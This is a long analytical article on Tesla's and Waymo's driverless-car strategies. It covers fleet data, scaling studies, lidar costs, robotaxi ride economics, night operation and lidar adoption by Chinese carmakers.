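Supporters of Tesla often cite how far its cars drive. Teslarati reports a claim by Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy that the fleet generates the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, or about 4.4 million hours. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 48 billion miles a year, close to the 50 billion that Contrary Research estimated in 2025. Both figures therefore appear to count all the driving that Teslas do, not just the driving that Tesla records.

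Tesla receives video of only a small part of its customers' driving. Its *Data Provision Disclosure* describes clips of several megabytes, collected "only in limited scenarios". Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice* explains that the car processes camera data on board by default, and that sharing recordings for training requires the owner's consent. After a serious event such as a collision, however, the car can send a short clip even if the owner has not opted in. A table in Drive Tesla Canada's *Your data belongs to you* shows that Tesla also uses odometer readings for fleet analysis, so it can count a car's miles without video of them.

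Tesla has not published how many owners share video or how many clips it receives. Even if ten million cars each sent one ten-second clip a day, Tesla would get 28,000 hours of video a day, less than 1 per cent of the time those cars spend driving. Discarding the rest does little harm, since most driving is staying in a lane. The size of the fleet helps Tesla mainly by giving its triggers more chances to catch unusual events.

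### Events that happen once in a million miles

Unusual events matter because fatal crashes are so rare. Koopman uses a rough figure of one death per 100 million miles for human drivers. Over that distance, a self-driving car would encounter an event that occurs once every million miles about 100 times. If it mishandled the event every time, and one mistake in 100 killed someone, this event alone would cause as many deaths per mile as human drivers do overall.

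Drivers face many kinds of hazardous situations. If there were 50 equally dangerous kinds, a driverless car would meet 5,000 such situations in 100 million miles. To match the human death rate, it would have to handle 98 per cent of them correctly, even if it never had a fatal crash in ordinary driving. Koopman concludes that the training data must include hazardous situations from at least billions of miles, and perhaps many more.

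The table shows how often each fleet would meet an event in a year, using the earlier mileage estimates for FSD and Waymo.

| Event happens once in | All Teslas, 50 billion miles | Teslas on FSD, 10.4 billion miles | Waymo, 125 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 50,000 | 10,400 | 125 |
| 100 million miles | 500 | 104 | About 1 |
| 1 billion miles | 50 | 10 | About 1 in eight years |

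In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company reports meeting one-in-a-million events every week, which fits the first row. Its experience is thinner for rarer events. If an event happens at random once every *m* miles, the probability that a fleet has never met it after *M* miles is

*e*^(−*M*/*m*).

After 200 million miles, there is about a one-in-seven chance that Waymo's cars have never encountered an event that happens on average once in 100 million miles. After a billion miles, which Tesla's cars cover in about a week, the chance would be about one in 22,000.

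However, Koopman doubts that Tesla's miles are as useful as Waymo's. Tesla's cameras record less about each scene, and ordinary owners do not look for hazards as trained test drivers might. Tesla also wants its software to work everywhere, which exposes it to more kinds of rare event than a company that operates in selected cities. A trigger for saving footage can find only events that its author anticipated or that the software flagged as unusual, so a fleet may encounter an event 500 times a year without recording it.

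### Fleet size and the design of the software

Koopman argues that the number of cars and the quality of their sensors push a company towards a particular kind of software. Tesla has too much data for people to label by hand, so it needs a method that learns automatically, such as end-to-end learning, which trains one network to turn video directly into driving commands.

A company with few cars has less data, but its sensors record each scene in more detail. It can afford to have people label the recordings, and it can train separate modules to recognise pedestrians, read traffic lights or plan a path. Engineers can test each module by itself and write rules for unusual cases. Koopman notes that in a large team, labelling can take thousands of full-time staff.

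Whether a company uses separate modules or a single end-to-end network affects how it checks its software. If a car with separate modules stops in front of a pedestrian and a red light, engineers can confirm that it detected both. With a purely end-to-end network, they know only that the car stopped, and it may have reacted to something irrelevant, such as a missing manhole cover. Koopman therefore expects an end-to-end system to need far more data, both to train it and to show that it is safe.

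Waymo's software has changed since he made this argument. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model trained end to end. One part combines camera, lidar and radar data to locate objects quickly. Another, trained with Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. A third uses the results of both to predict what other road users will do and to plan a path. Training corrects all three parts based on errors in the final plan.

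Waymo has kept some of the advantages of modules. Its engineers can still inspect the objects that the first part of the system detects, and a separate safety system checks each planned path against the laws of physics and traffic rules. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* concludes that both sides exaggerate their differences. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo told an interviewer that "end-to-end" describes how a company trains a network, which can still consist of modules.

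The link Koopman drew between fleet size and software is therefore weaker than it was. Part of the change fits his reasoning, because Waymo has far more data than when robotaxi companies had tens or hundreds of cars. But Waymo kept its lidar, so end-to-end learning does not require using only cameras. His forecast that other companies would find out whether robotaxis were viable long before Tesla launched one has held up well, although Tesla did start carrying passengers without a driver, using cameras and end-to-end learning.

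### What more data buys

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel et al., 2025) measured how much driving models improve with more data. The study used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, or 5.6 million miles, which Tesla's cars together cover in about an hour. The researchers trained 84 models to predict the movements of the car and of other road users. Larger models trained on more data made better predictions. They also failed less often in simulation, where a failure meant causing a collision or making much more or less progress than a human driver.

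This result favours a company with plenty of data. For a tenfold increase in computing, the best strategy was to make the model 4.3 times as large and use 2.8 times as much data. The best driving models were about one-fiftieth the size of a language model trained with the same amount of computing, so they needed much more data for their size. But the improvement slowed as training grew. This may be because the dataset was limited, in which case more cars would help, or because other people's driving is partly unpredictable, which no amount of data would change.

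A car can also collect useful training data by recording other road users. Baniodeh and colleagues found that models trained only on the movements of other road users could still predict the recording car's movements reasonably well. Ten miles of this data were as useful as two or three miles of data on the car's own driving. All the recordings came from Waymo's cars, which have extensive sensors, so the data may be less useful when a car measures other road users less precisely.

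The second study was nearer to Tesla's approach. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained networks on up to 8,192 hours of camera video from more than ten countries. The networks had to predict where the car would be three seconds later. For the smaller network, the error after *x* hours of training data followed

error = 0.543 + 1.358 × *x*^(−0.396),

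where an error of about 1 is the result with 16 hours. At 8,192 hours the formula gives 0.581. Since the error can never fall below 0.543, even unlimited data would reduce it by less than 7 per cent.

| Further cut in error | Extra hours needed | Paid drivers at $40 an hour | Time Tesla's fleet takes to drive them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,000 | $160,000 | About 1 minute |
| 3% | 29,000 | $1.2 million | About 10 minutes |
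| 5% | 273,000 | $10.9 million | About 1.5 hours |

The driver costs and fleet times in the table are rough calculations from the figures above. They suggest that ordinary driving data is not scarce, since a company owned by Alphabet could easily pay $11 million for it. Data on rare events would cost much more to collect. A billion miles with paid drivers would cost $1.6 billion at $1.60 a mile, and Tesla avoids most of that cost by using customers' cars.

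The formula's limit applies to one small network, not to cameras in general. A larger network reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours of data, 63 per cent less. More data helped less when the networks had to keep a simulated car in its lane. The distance they drove before leaving the road levelled off at about one kilometre once they had 256 hours of training data, and larger networks did no better.

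Waymo's models did keep improving in simulation, but they were trained on over 50 times as much data and received the tracked positions of other road users instead of raw images. The two results do not show whether lidar or the extra data made the difference. Both studies also measured performance across many scenarios, so they are weak evidence of how much data a car needs to handle the rarest and most dangerous ones.

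### What a customer's mile can teach

Lee argues in his newsletter Understanding AI that watching a good driver is a poor way to learn, so the number of miles is not decisive. His main example is an experiment in which Stéphane Ross, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, trained a program to imitate his own play in the racing game SuperTuxKart. Ross rarely left the middle of the track, so the program never learned how to get back to it. A small mistake took it somewhere unfamiliar, where it made a larger one. After training on a million frames of Ross's driving, it crashed as often as it had after a few thousand.

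Ross then took turns with the program at the controls and used his corrections for training. By the third lap the program drove almost perfectly. Lee compares this with Waymo's practice of letting the software drive until a safety driver has to correct it. On this view, most of Tesla's 50 billion miles are of little use for training, because they record people driving well and contain no examples of what happens after the software makes a mistake.

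But Tesla also has customers who use FSD. They do roughly what Ross did, because the software drives and they take over when it goes wrong. Lee's objection to this data is that customers also take over for other reasons, such as a toilet stop. Suppose a customer does so once every 10 miles, while the software makes a mistake once every *m* miles. The share of takeovers that follow a real mistake is

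10 / (10 + *m*).

Driver takeovers become a weaker training signal as the software improves. The share that is useful falls from 91 per cent when the software makes a mistake every mile to 1 per cent when it makes one every 1,000 miles.

Lee's calculation also shows how much Tesla could gain by filtering its data. If FSD made one mistake per 1,000 miles, 10.4 billion FSD miles a year would include about 10 million real corrections among a billion takeovers. Tesla could look for takeovers in which the software's planned path would have hit something. But if a nervous customer switches FSD off before reaching a crash scene, Tesla can't learn how the software would have handled it. Professional safety drivers can let the software continue for longer and write down why they intervened.

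Simulation may further reduce the value of a large fleet. Waymo (2026) describes a model that generates realistic camera and lidar data, and Waymo's software drives billions of miles in such virtual worlds. The Decoder reports that the model can turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with several camera views and a lidar point cloud. Waymo could therefore learn from rare events that other people's cars have filmed. Koopman cautions that a simulator still has to produce the events that matter, and engineers may not know which those are. Waymo says that neither simulation nor supervised driving can replace driverless miles, though it has an interest in saying so.

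### Lidar on a few cars, cameras on many

A company can use lidar for training without fitting it to the cars it sells. It puts a lidar and a camera on the same test car and matches each laser reflection to a point in the camera's image. The measured distances to those points serve as the correct answers when a network learns to estimate distance from images. The trained network can then run in a car that has only cameras.

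The equipment for collecting lidar data from ordinary cars has become much cheaper. *ROVR-Open-Dataset* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a sealed box, containing one car-grade lidar and one camera, that fits on an ordinary car and cost roughly a hundredth as much as a research vehicle's equipment. The team used it to collect about 200,000 images with distance measurements in North America, Europe and Asia. The cheaper lidar measures fewer points in each scene, but these were enough to train good models. Models trained on KITTI, an older and less varied dataset, did much worse on the new images. A company therefore benefits from collecting lidar data in many places, even if it needs few cars.

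Tesla collects road data with both its customers' cars and its own test cars. Its *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice* (2023) describes marked, company-owned cars with cameras and other sensors. Luminar reported that Tesla was its largest lidar customer in the first quarter of 2024 and accounted for more than 10 per cent of its revenue, or over $2 million. Equipping 1,000 test cars with $12,300 of extra sensors each would cost $12.3 million, about $7.50 for every car Tesla delivered in 2025. This is a cheap way to get much of lidar's value for training, but it does not replace lidar on the road. A network trained on lidar distances still has to work from camera images, which may show almost nothing at night or in glare.

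Weinberger's reasoning no longer rules out lidar on customers' cars either. Now that a lidar costs about $200, a carmaker could have its customers pay for both cameras and lidar, and collect lidar measurements from hundreds of thousands of cars. Tesla would gain less from this than a new competitor would, at least at first. Its 10.2 million existing cars would still send only video, and a network that relied on lidar could not learn directly from that video.

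## Running a driverless taxi service

A carmaker can sell driving software that still makes mistakes, because the owner sits at the wheel and corrects them without pay. A taxi company using the same software has to pay someone to do this. If a driver earns $20 an hour and completes two rides in that time, each ride costs $10 in wages, before the cost of the car. At the same pace, a trained safety driver earning $40 an hour costs $20 a ride. That is more than the average fare of about $15, so the company loses money on the average trip until it can remove the safety driver.

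The wages and the pace are assumptions. The $15 fare is sscheele's rough estimate of a robotaxi's yearly revenue, $100,000, divided by the number of rides a Waymo car gives in a year. Fares may well be higher. At the $5.72 a kilometre that Electrek reported, a typical California trip of 4.25 miles would cost $39, though prices per kilometre tend to be highest on short trips. The calculations below use the lower fare because it makes expensive sensors harder to justify.

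### The sensor cost of one ride

In mid-2026 Waymo was giving 500,000 paid rides a week with 3,871 cars, or about 18 rides a day for each car. At that pace, a car would give roughly 33,700 rides over five years. Waymo's sensors cost $12,300 more per car than Tesla's cameras, which comes to 37 cents a ride, or 48 cents with interest at 10 per cent. Waymo saves about twenty times as much per ride by not paying a driver.

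Waymo has since become busier. Its filings with the California regulator show about 357,000 rides a week in the state in September, up from 315,000 in June (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). If California still accounted for 63 per cent of all its rides, as in June, Waymo was giving about 567,000 a week nationally. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, puts the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October. That works out to about 20 rides a day per car, which lowers the sensor gap to 33 cents before interest.

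The number of rides per car varies widely between cities. Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles (Herger 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). Those cars give up to 24 rides a day each, while the rest of the fleet averages about 16. In Denver, where Waymo opened in September, it has only a few dozen cars. Sensors therefore cost more per ride in a new city than in San Francisco, but even at five rides a day the gap would be $1.78 with interest, still far below the wage.

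In the third quarter, Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California for 4.08 million rides, or more than eight miles a ride. The cars had no passenger, and so earned nothing, for 47.9 per cent of those miles, up from 41.1 per cent in the second quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was positioning cars for new areas. Empty driving raises the sensor cost of a paid mile from 6.5 cents to 12.5 cents. The cost per ride already includes the empty miles.

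Waymo's total mileage also supports the per-mile formula's assumption of 50,000 miles a year per car. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports 50 million miles a quarter, which 4,000 cars would cover by averaging 50,000 miles a year each.

### The other costs of a ride

The table compares the cost of the sensors with the other costs of a ride. The ride counts, the miles per ride and the rate of remote help reflect Waymo's operations, and the van's price is Morgan Stanley's estimate. The remaining prices, wages and times are assumptions.

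| Cost | Basis | Per ride |
|---|---|---|
| Complete Ojai van | $125,000, repaid over five years at 10 per cent | $4.90 |
| The van's sensors, beyond the cost of a Tesla's cameras (part of the $4.90) | $8,900 | $0.35 |
| Cleaning and depot work | $20 a car a day | $1.08 |
| Charging | 8.2 miles at 0.35 kWh a mile and $0.20 a kWh | $0.57 |
| Remote staff | 4 calls per 100 rides, five minutes each, $30 an hour | $0.10 |
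| Maps | $1 million a year for each city | $0.30 with 500 cars, $2.97 with 50 |
| Human driver, for comparison | $20 an hour, two rides an hour | $10.00 |

In a city where the service runs 500 cars, a driverless ride costs about $7 before insurance, repairs, customer support and engineers. That leaves $8 of a $15 fare to cover them. With a human driver, the same ride would lose $2 before those expenses.

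Remote staff look almost free in the table, but if they spend three quarters of their time waiting between calls, their cost rises to 40 cents a ride. Hubbard counts 161,824 times that they helped a car in California during the quarter. The rate per mile was the same as in the second quarter, although a much larger share of the miles were driven empty, so cars seem to need help about as often without a passenger as with one.

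A sensor can pay for itself by reducing the number of remote calls for help. At MacroPolo's price of $276, a lidar costs $73 a year with interest, as much as 29 calls at $2.50 each. A Waymo car needs about 270 calls a year, so the operator would lose money by removing the lidar if that increased calls by 11 per cent.

Maps divide the two camps almost as sharply as lidar does. In an interview summarised by Brad Ideas, Karpathy argued that nobody could afford to map the whole world and keep the maps current. Templeton answered that a company with a large fleet can build and update its maps from the cars' own recordings, and that it would be foolish to throw that information away. Mapping is harder for a carmaker, whose customers drive everywhere, than for a taxi company, which needs maps only where its taxis go. In a small new city, though, maps can cost a taxi company more per ride than sensors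 do.

Losing part of the service is more expensive than any of this hardware. Waymo paused freeway rides from May to July 2026. In July and August, while access was gradually returning, California rides averaged about 288,000 a week, 27,000 fewer than in June. At $15 a ride, that is about $400,000 a week in fares, compared with about $130,000 a week for the extra sensors on Waymo's roughly 2,100 California cars. Hubbard notes that the dip coincides with the freeway pause, but other factors may have contributed. In November, California's motor vehicle department barred driverless freeway driving and Waymo suspended it nationwide, so the company has lost those trips despite its large sensor set.

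### Why Waymo still removes sensors

Waymo tested its software first on Toyota Priuses and Lexus SUVs and later on Chrysler minivans. The Jaguar carries Waymo's fifth-generation hardware and the Ojai carries the sixth. The sixth generation has 23 sensors, down from 40 in the fifth, mostly because Waymo removed cameras. When it announced the change in 2024, Waymo said the smaller set still gave overlapping views all round the car, up to 500 metres away, by day and night.

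If sensors cost so little per ride, it is odd that Waymo's engineers bothered. The reason is probably the size of the fleet they were designing for. A redesign that costs *E* in engineering and saves *s* on each of *N* cars pays off when

*N* × *s* > *E*.

The estimates for the two generations differ by about $3,400 a car. On 2,500 cars that saves $8.5 million, enough to pay 28 engineers for a year at $300,000 each. Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a report by the news site Semafor that Stumpf cites. On 16,000 more cars the saving is $54 million, enough to pay 180 engineers for a year.

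The plan may slip, as earlier ones have. In 2018 Waymo announced an order for up to 20,000 Jaguars, and Alphabet planned to add up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans. Eight years later the whole fleet is about 4,000 cars. Waymo has money for the attempt, since it arranged $5 billion of debt in September. At Morgan Stanley's price, 16,000 Ojais would cost $2 billion, including about $150 million for sensors.

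Fewer parts also break less often. If each sensor has a 2 per cent chance of failing in a year, the chance that a car with *n* sensors has at least one failure is

1 − 0.98ⁿ.

If each sensor independently has a 2 per cent chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails is 55 per cent for a car with 40 sensors and 37 per cent for a car with 23. On average, the smaller set avoids one failure per car every three years. If each repair costs a day's takings of about $275, Waymo gains only $94 a year per car from the better reliability, against about $900 from the lower purchase price. Reliability would matter as much as price only if sensors failed nearly ten times as often as assumed, or if repairs kept cars off the road for well over a week.

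Waymo's choice to keep all six radars also fits a business that sells rides. At an assumed $300 each, the radars cost $475 a year, less than two days' fares, so they pay for themselves if they keep the car working on two more wet days a year. Waymo has also said it can swap parts to suit a city, for instance by adding sensor cleaning where winters are cold. A carmaker can't do this as easily because it doesn't know where its customers will drive.

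### Lidar as the quickest route to a launch

Templeton's case for lidar as the fastest way to launch, whatever its price, depends on developers being able to estimate when lidar would become affordable but not when cameras alone would be reliable enough. They could estimate the first date because electronics prices fall in a familiar pattern. A company that chose cameras therefore accepted a delay of unknown length.

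Templeton also answered Karpathy's complaint that extra sensors make the software more complex. He thought a simpler design that doesn't work yet isn't really simpler than a complicated one that does. The teams using lidar and maps told him that detecting objects was no longer among their biggest problems, and that most of their remaining work was on unusual situations. Some expected to drop lidar eventually, but only once they had a service running and a lead over Tesla.

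Lidar's price fell to about $200, as forecast, but the evidence for the timing forecast is mixed. Waymo opened a service without safety drivers to the public in October 2020. Tesla's taxis first carried passengers in June 2025, with an employee in the front seat. But Google had started work in 2009, eleven years before Waymo's public launch. Tesla began fitting its camera hardware in October 2016 and was running driverless cars in six metropolitan areas by July 2026, less than ten years later. Tesla also started with much better neural networks than Google had in 2009, so neither the launch dates nor the development times isolate the effect of lidar.

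Lidar alone was not enough for a company to succeed. Argo AI and Cruise both used it, but Argo AI closed in 2022 and Cruise had to suspend its service after an accident in 2023.

Levinson's point about heavy use also applies to single trips. The same $12,300 of sensors would cost $1.80 on a 12-mile trip in a private car, compared with 48 cents on a Waymo ride, even counting the miles the Waymo drives empty.

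In the comments on *Tesla reveals impressive new details on autonomy plans* (brad, 2019), a blog post by Templeton praising Tesla's technical presentation, a reader argued instead that it is much easier to add lidar to a system that turns out to need it than to remove it from one that depends on it. Starting with cameras would therefore keep more options open. Templeton replied that nobody had yet solved the problem without lidar, and that the important question was when cameras alone would come close enough to cameras plus lidar that lidar was no longer worth its price. Waymo still uses lidar and Tesla has not added it, so neither company has tested the reader's claim so far.

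### Tesla's taxis without lidar

Tesla opened its service in Austin with 10 to 12 Model Y cars and added the Cybercab in September 2026 (Moon, 2026, *Tesla starts offering Cybercab robotaxi rides*). By December the service had more than 1,300 vehicles, according to Robotaxi Tracker, a site that relies partly on sightings by the public (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). The Cybercab runs only in Austin and Dallas, and Tesla plans to start it in Miami on December 10.

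Tesla's mileage has grown very quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Miles driven by then | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 22 | 380,000 unsupervised | Compton |
| September 3 | 1 million unsupervised | Dow |
| End of September | Nearly 2 million unsupervised | 刘 |
| December 2 | More than 10 million "autonomous" | Kothari |

The July figure is from Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, and the September 3 figure is from Dow (2026), in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*. Kothari points out that Tesla did not explain whether the 10 million includes supervised driving. 常岩CY (2026), in *特斯拉Robotaxi车队累计行驶里程超1609万公里*, gives an average of about 81,000 miles a day in mid-October and 230,000 in early December. If the average rose steadily between those dates, Tesla would have added about 7 million miles to the roughly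 3 million it would have reached by mid-October. That would account for the 10 million without any supervised miles, provided that the daily averages exclude them too.

Waymo drives 10 million miles in about 18 days. In late October, Musk celebrated a week in which Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin, but Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles as Tesla nationally (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). Tesla's daily mileage has nearly tripled since then.

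On these figures, each Tesla covers about 177 miles a day, more than the 137 a Waymo car averages. That is surprising for a younger service that until recently closed at night. The public count may miss some of Tesla's cars, or the cars may drive many miles without passengers. IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队里程破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026) puts Tesla's Austin service area at 689 square miles, more than four times the area Bloomberg estimated for Waymo there, so Tesla's cars may travel farther to reach each passenger. Without ride counts from Tesla, nobody outside the company can work out its cost per ride.

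Almost all of this driving takes place in Texas and Florida, which restrict driverless cars less than other states do. Kothari reports in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* that Tesla still has a supervising driver in each car in the San Francisco area. Tesla therefore still pays the wages there that its taxis are supposed to save.

### Night driving and grey kittens

Tesla's operating hours have been one limit on its robotaxi earnings. When the service opened in June 2025, passengers could request rides from 6 a.m. to midnight. By September 2026, it closed at 10 p.m. in all six of its Texas and Florida areas. In early October, Tesla moved the Austin closing time to 11 p.m. *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* (Lambert, 2026) quotes Musk saying that the main obstacle to running later was the need to avoid running over pets that are hard to see at night,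 such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac".

Lambert argues that this is precisely the weakness of cameras, and that lidar would solve it. The physics partly supports him. A camera can detect an animal only if it differs enough from the road to stand out from random variation in the light. A simple measure of how well it stands out is

*c* × √(*k* × *n*),

where *c* is the contrast between animal and road, *k* the number of pixels the animal covers and *n* the number of photons each pixel collects. Engineers often look for a value of about 5. Suppose a kitten covers 400 pixels at 20 metres and each pixel collects 100 photons. If the contrast is 5 per cent, the value is 10 at 20 metres and falls to 5 at 40 metres. A car doing 40 miles an hour needs about 36 metres to stop, so it would see the kitten just in time. If the contrast is only 2 per cent, the camera can't detect the kitten reliably until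 it is 16 metres away, and only a car doing 25 miles an hour or less could stop.

Software can improve how well cameras detect things in the dark. IT之家's *马斯克：Robotaxi夜间运营延长至23点* (2026) reports Musk's reply that ordinary cameras can see well in the dark once AI analyses the photon counts. A network that works on raw readings can combine several frames, which has the same effect as covering an animal with more pixels. But the car keeps moving while it collects the frames. Tesla's manual for the Cybercab warns that unlit roads limit what its cameras can capture.

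Lidar has limits here too. A lidar with pulses a tenth of a degree apart gets only about six points from a kitten 20 centimetres long at 40 metres, enough to detect an object but hardly enough to identify it. A Waymo car equipped with lidar killed a cat called KitKat late one night in 2025, though a single accident can't show how often either system fails.

Tesla then extended its hours without adding a sensor. By October 23 its Austin service ran until 1 a.m., according to Rockweew's *Tesla leva robô-táxi ao autódromo de Austin para o GP de F1* (2026). This weakens the claim that Tesla needed lidar to operate late at night, though the company extended its hours more slowly than it expected. In early September its AI chief, Elluswamy, had predicted round-the-clock service in about a month, after the next addition to the v15 software (IT之家, *特斯拉：预计将于下月实现Robotaxi 24小时全天候运营*, 2026).

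The delay is expensive compared with the sensor. If a car gives one ride per late-night hour and earns $8 per ride after running costs, each extra hour of nightly service brings in $2,920 a year. Waymo's full set of extra sensors costs $3,245 a year, so it would pay for itself by adding a little more than an hour a night. A single $200 lidar costs $53 a year, which seven rides would cover.

A reader in the 2019 discussion had already asked why Tesla wouldn't spend another $5,000 per robotaxi on cases like night driving, where cameras fall short, if each one would earn more than $200,000. Templeton answered that no lidar on the market then suited Tesla's production cars. Suitable lidar is now available, so the remaining reasons for leaving it out of the Cybercab are the ones Karpathy gave about engineers' time and production, along with Tesla's confidence that its cameras will be enough.

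### Selling robotaxis or keeping them

The same reader asked why a carmaker would sell a car for $40,000, or sell it at all, if the car could earn $200,000 over its life. Another reader replied that Tesla could not raise the capital to build hundreds of thousands of cars and keep them. Its bonds were then yielding over 8 per cent, and customers were paying for the cars and serving as unpaid safety drivers.

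The first reader did not think capital was the obstacle. If Tesla cut the cost of a Model 3 lease by $10,000, he calculated, it would spend $3 billion on 300,000 cars and get them all back after three years, ready to earn $60 billion as taxis. But Tesla offered poor lease terms, which suggested to him that the company did not believe its own forecast. Templeton added that investors did not seem to believe it either, since the share price had not jumped. Their doubts were justified, because Tesla had no driverless taxi service in 2022, when cars leased in 2019 would have come back.

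Tesla now has both a service and a car it could sell, so the comparison is easier to make. If it keeps a Cybercab, it gives up the $29,990 price and the $299 monthly subscription. Spread over five years at 10 per cent interest, the price is worth $7,911 a year, and the subscription adds $3,588. Keeping the car therefore pays when its rides earn more than

$7,911 + $3,588 = $11,499 a year

after running costs. At $8 a ride that takes about four rides a day. At $4, which may be closer to the truth if Tesla charges less than Waymo, it takes eight. Waymo's cars give about twenty. The calculation even flatters selling, because the subscription obliges Tesla to pay for tyres, windscreens and routine maintenance. On these figures Tesla should keep a Cybercab almost anywhere that passengers want rides, which agrees with Musk's expectation that nearly all of them will stay in its fleet.

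At a larger scale, limited capital and demand could still favor selling cars over running them as taxis. Musk has spoken of two million Cybercabs in the United States. At an assumed $25,000 each, they would cost $50 billion to build, more than the $45.4 billion that Tesla held in cash and investments in September. There may also be too few passengers. If each car made as many trips as Waymo's did in mid-2026, about 535,000 cars could provide all 3.6 billion ride-hailing trips that Americans take in a year. Serving the busiest hours would take more cars, and lower fares would attract more riders, but two million is nearly four times 535,000. Once the best cities have enough taxis, Tesla may earn more by selling an extra car than by operating it.

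Owning the fleet also gives an operator control over the cars. Templeton expected Waymo, Cruise and Zoox to keep their cars partly for this reason. The technology would change quickly in the early years, and a company that found a safety fault might have to stop its whole fleet at once. Waymo could halt its freeway rides in November without having to explain the decision to thousands of car owners. If it had sold the cars with a promise of freeway driving, the owners could have sued, as Tesla's customers have done over Full Self-Driving.

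Tesla uses its sale terms to try to keep that control after a sale. Muller (2026) describes the initial purchase agreements in *Tesla's Cybercab*. An owner can't use the car for ride-hailing or deliveries without Tesla's authorisation, and generally can't lend it to anyone without riding along. An owner who sells it without permission faces a penalty of at least $50,000, and Tesla can disable the car remotely. Tesla also limits where the car can go and may change those limits. A third reader in the 2019 discussion had predicted something similar. He thought that if Tesla could force owners to use only its ride network, it would earn as much from selling the cars as from keeping them, with less capital and risk.

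Under the terms, the customer pays for the car, but Tesla decides who may earn money from it. The subscription also covers windscreens and maintenance, so Tesla can arrange to realign the cameras itself, which makes calibration easier than in other private cars.

Selling robotaxis instead of operating them weakens the financial case for better sensors. A Cybercab in Tesla's own fleet earns more if an extra sensor lets it work later at night or in heavier rain. Once Tesla has sold the car, it collects the same $299 a month with or without that sensor, unless buyers will pay more for the added capability.

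## Lidar in cars for private buyers

A carmaker that fits lidar to a private car has to recover the cost from the buyer, because the car earns no fares. The Chinese carmakers Li Auto and Xiaomi put lidar on every version of their main models and include it in the price. BYD includes it on more expensive cars and sells it as an option on cheaper ones. In the United States, Rivian and General Motors (GM) want lidar for eyes-off driving (Level 3) and hope to charge for that feature later. XPeng and Volvo fitted lidar but later dropped it.

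### BYD's three tiers

In February 2025, BYD extended its driver assistance system, God's Eye, to nearly all its models and divided it into three tiers. God's Eye A, for its luxury brand Yangwang, has three lidars, and B, for larger and more expensive cars, usually has one. God's Eye C, for the cheap cars that make up most of BYD's sales, has cameras, radars and ultrasonic sensors but no lidar.

BYD does not charge separately for God's Eye software in any tier. According to 凤凰网's *比亚迪高管发声：天神之眼A/B/C软件终身免费* (2026), Du Guozhong, a deputy head of public relations at the company, wrote on December 9, 2026 that buyers of a new car with God's Eye C can add the lidar hardware of God's Eye B for 12,000 yuan (about $1,800), with no further charges.

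BYD's lidar option costs about twelve times as much as the sensor itself. BYD's vice-president Luo Zhongliang said in June that a lidar now costs about 1,000 yuan, down from about $1,500 five years ago (江瀚视野, *比亚迪：千元级激光雷达具备普及条件*, 2026). But the option also includes a computer about three times as fast, and its price has to cover years of software that BYD provides at no further charge.

BYD sells lidar as an option, so buyers pay for every sensor it installs. Du put the number of BYD cars with driver assistance at more than 4.19 million. Adding a 1,000-yuan lidar to each would have cost about 4.2 billion yuan, roughly an eighth of the company's net profit in 2025. BYD can afford that, but it would lose the money some buyers are willing to pay for the option.

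The option is expensive relative to the price of BYD's cheapest cars. *Лидар на крыше и цены от $15 тысяч*, in the Russian car magazine За рулем, describes a refreshed Seal 06 saloon with a lidar on the roof and prices from about $15,000. At $1,800, the hardware would add 12 per cent to that price.

### Lidar on every version

Xiaomi, a phone maker that began selling cars in 2024, at first put lidar only on the more expensive versions of its SU7 saloon, much as BYD did. The cheapest version, at 215,900 yuan, had none. In March 2025 three students died when one of the cheapest SU7s hit a concrete barrier at a motorway construction site, seconds after its driver-assistance system had warned the driver. Chinese media widely reported that the car lacked lidar, though nobody has shown that lidar would have prevented the crash. Three months after the crash, Xiaomi launched its next model, the YU7,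 with lidar on every version and a starting price of 253,500 yuan. In 2026 it made lidar standard on the updated SU7 too, and raised the starting price by only 4,000 yuan.

Li Auto, which sells large family cars, made lidar standard across its L series in May 2025. The cheapest L-series car, the L6, costs about 250,000 yuan. The company's customer service told 凤凰网 that the motorway driving, city driving and automatic parking features are free on its current cars, with no plan to change that. At Hesai's average price of 1,334 yuan, a single lidar is about 0.5 per cent of an L6's price, so Li Auto can easily include it.

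However, lidar did not protect Li Auto from its competitors. The company delivered about 406,000 cars in 2025, down from about 500,000 the year before, and began losing money again. Its problems had several causes, including a crowded market for large electric cars. Once most rivals at the same price also have lidar, it no longer gives buyers a reason to choose one brand over another.

### How a price war spreads lidar

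Chinese carmakers have been cutting prices since early 2023. One reason they still add lidar, despite its cost, is that buyers can see it, while better software is harder to judge in a showroom. According to 电科技网's *激光雷达不是护城河* (2026), a commentary on the dispute, new Chinese brands used lidar as a mark of quality when they moved upmarket. They could put the number of lidars in a model's name, and buyers learned to compare specification sheets.

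Suppose a maker earns a gross profit of *g* on each car and adds a lidar that costs *s* without raising the price. It comes out ahead if its sales grow by more than

*s* / (*g* − *s*).

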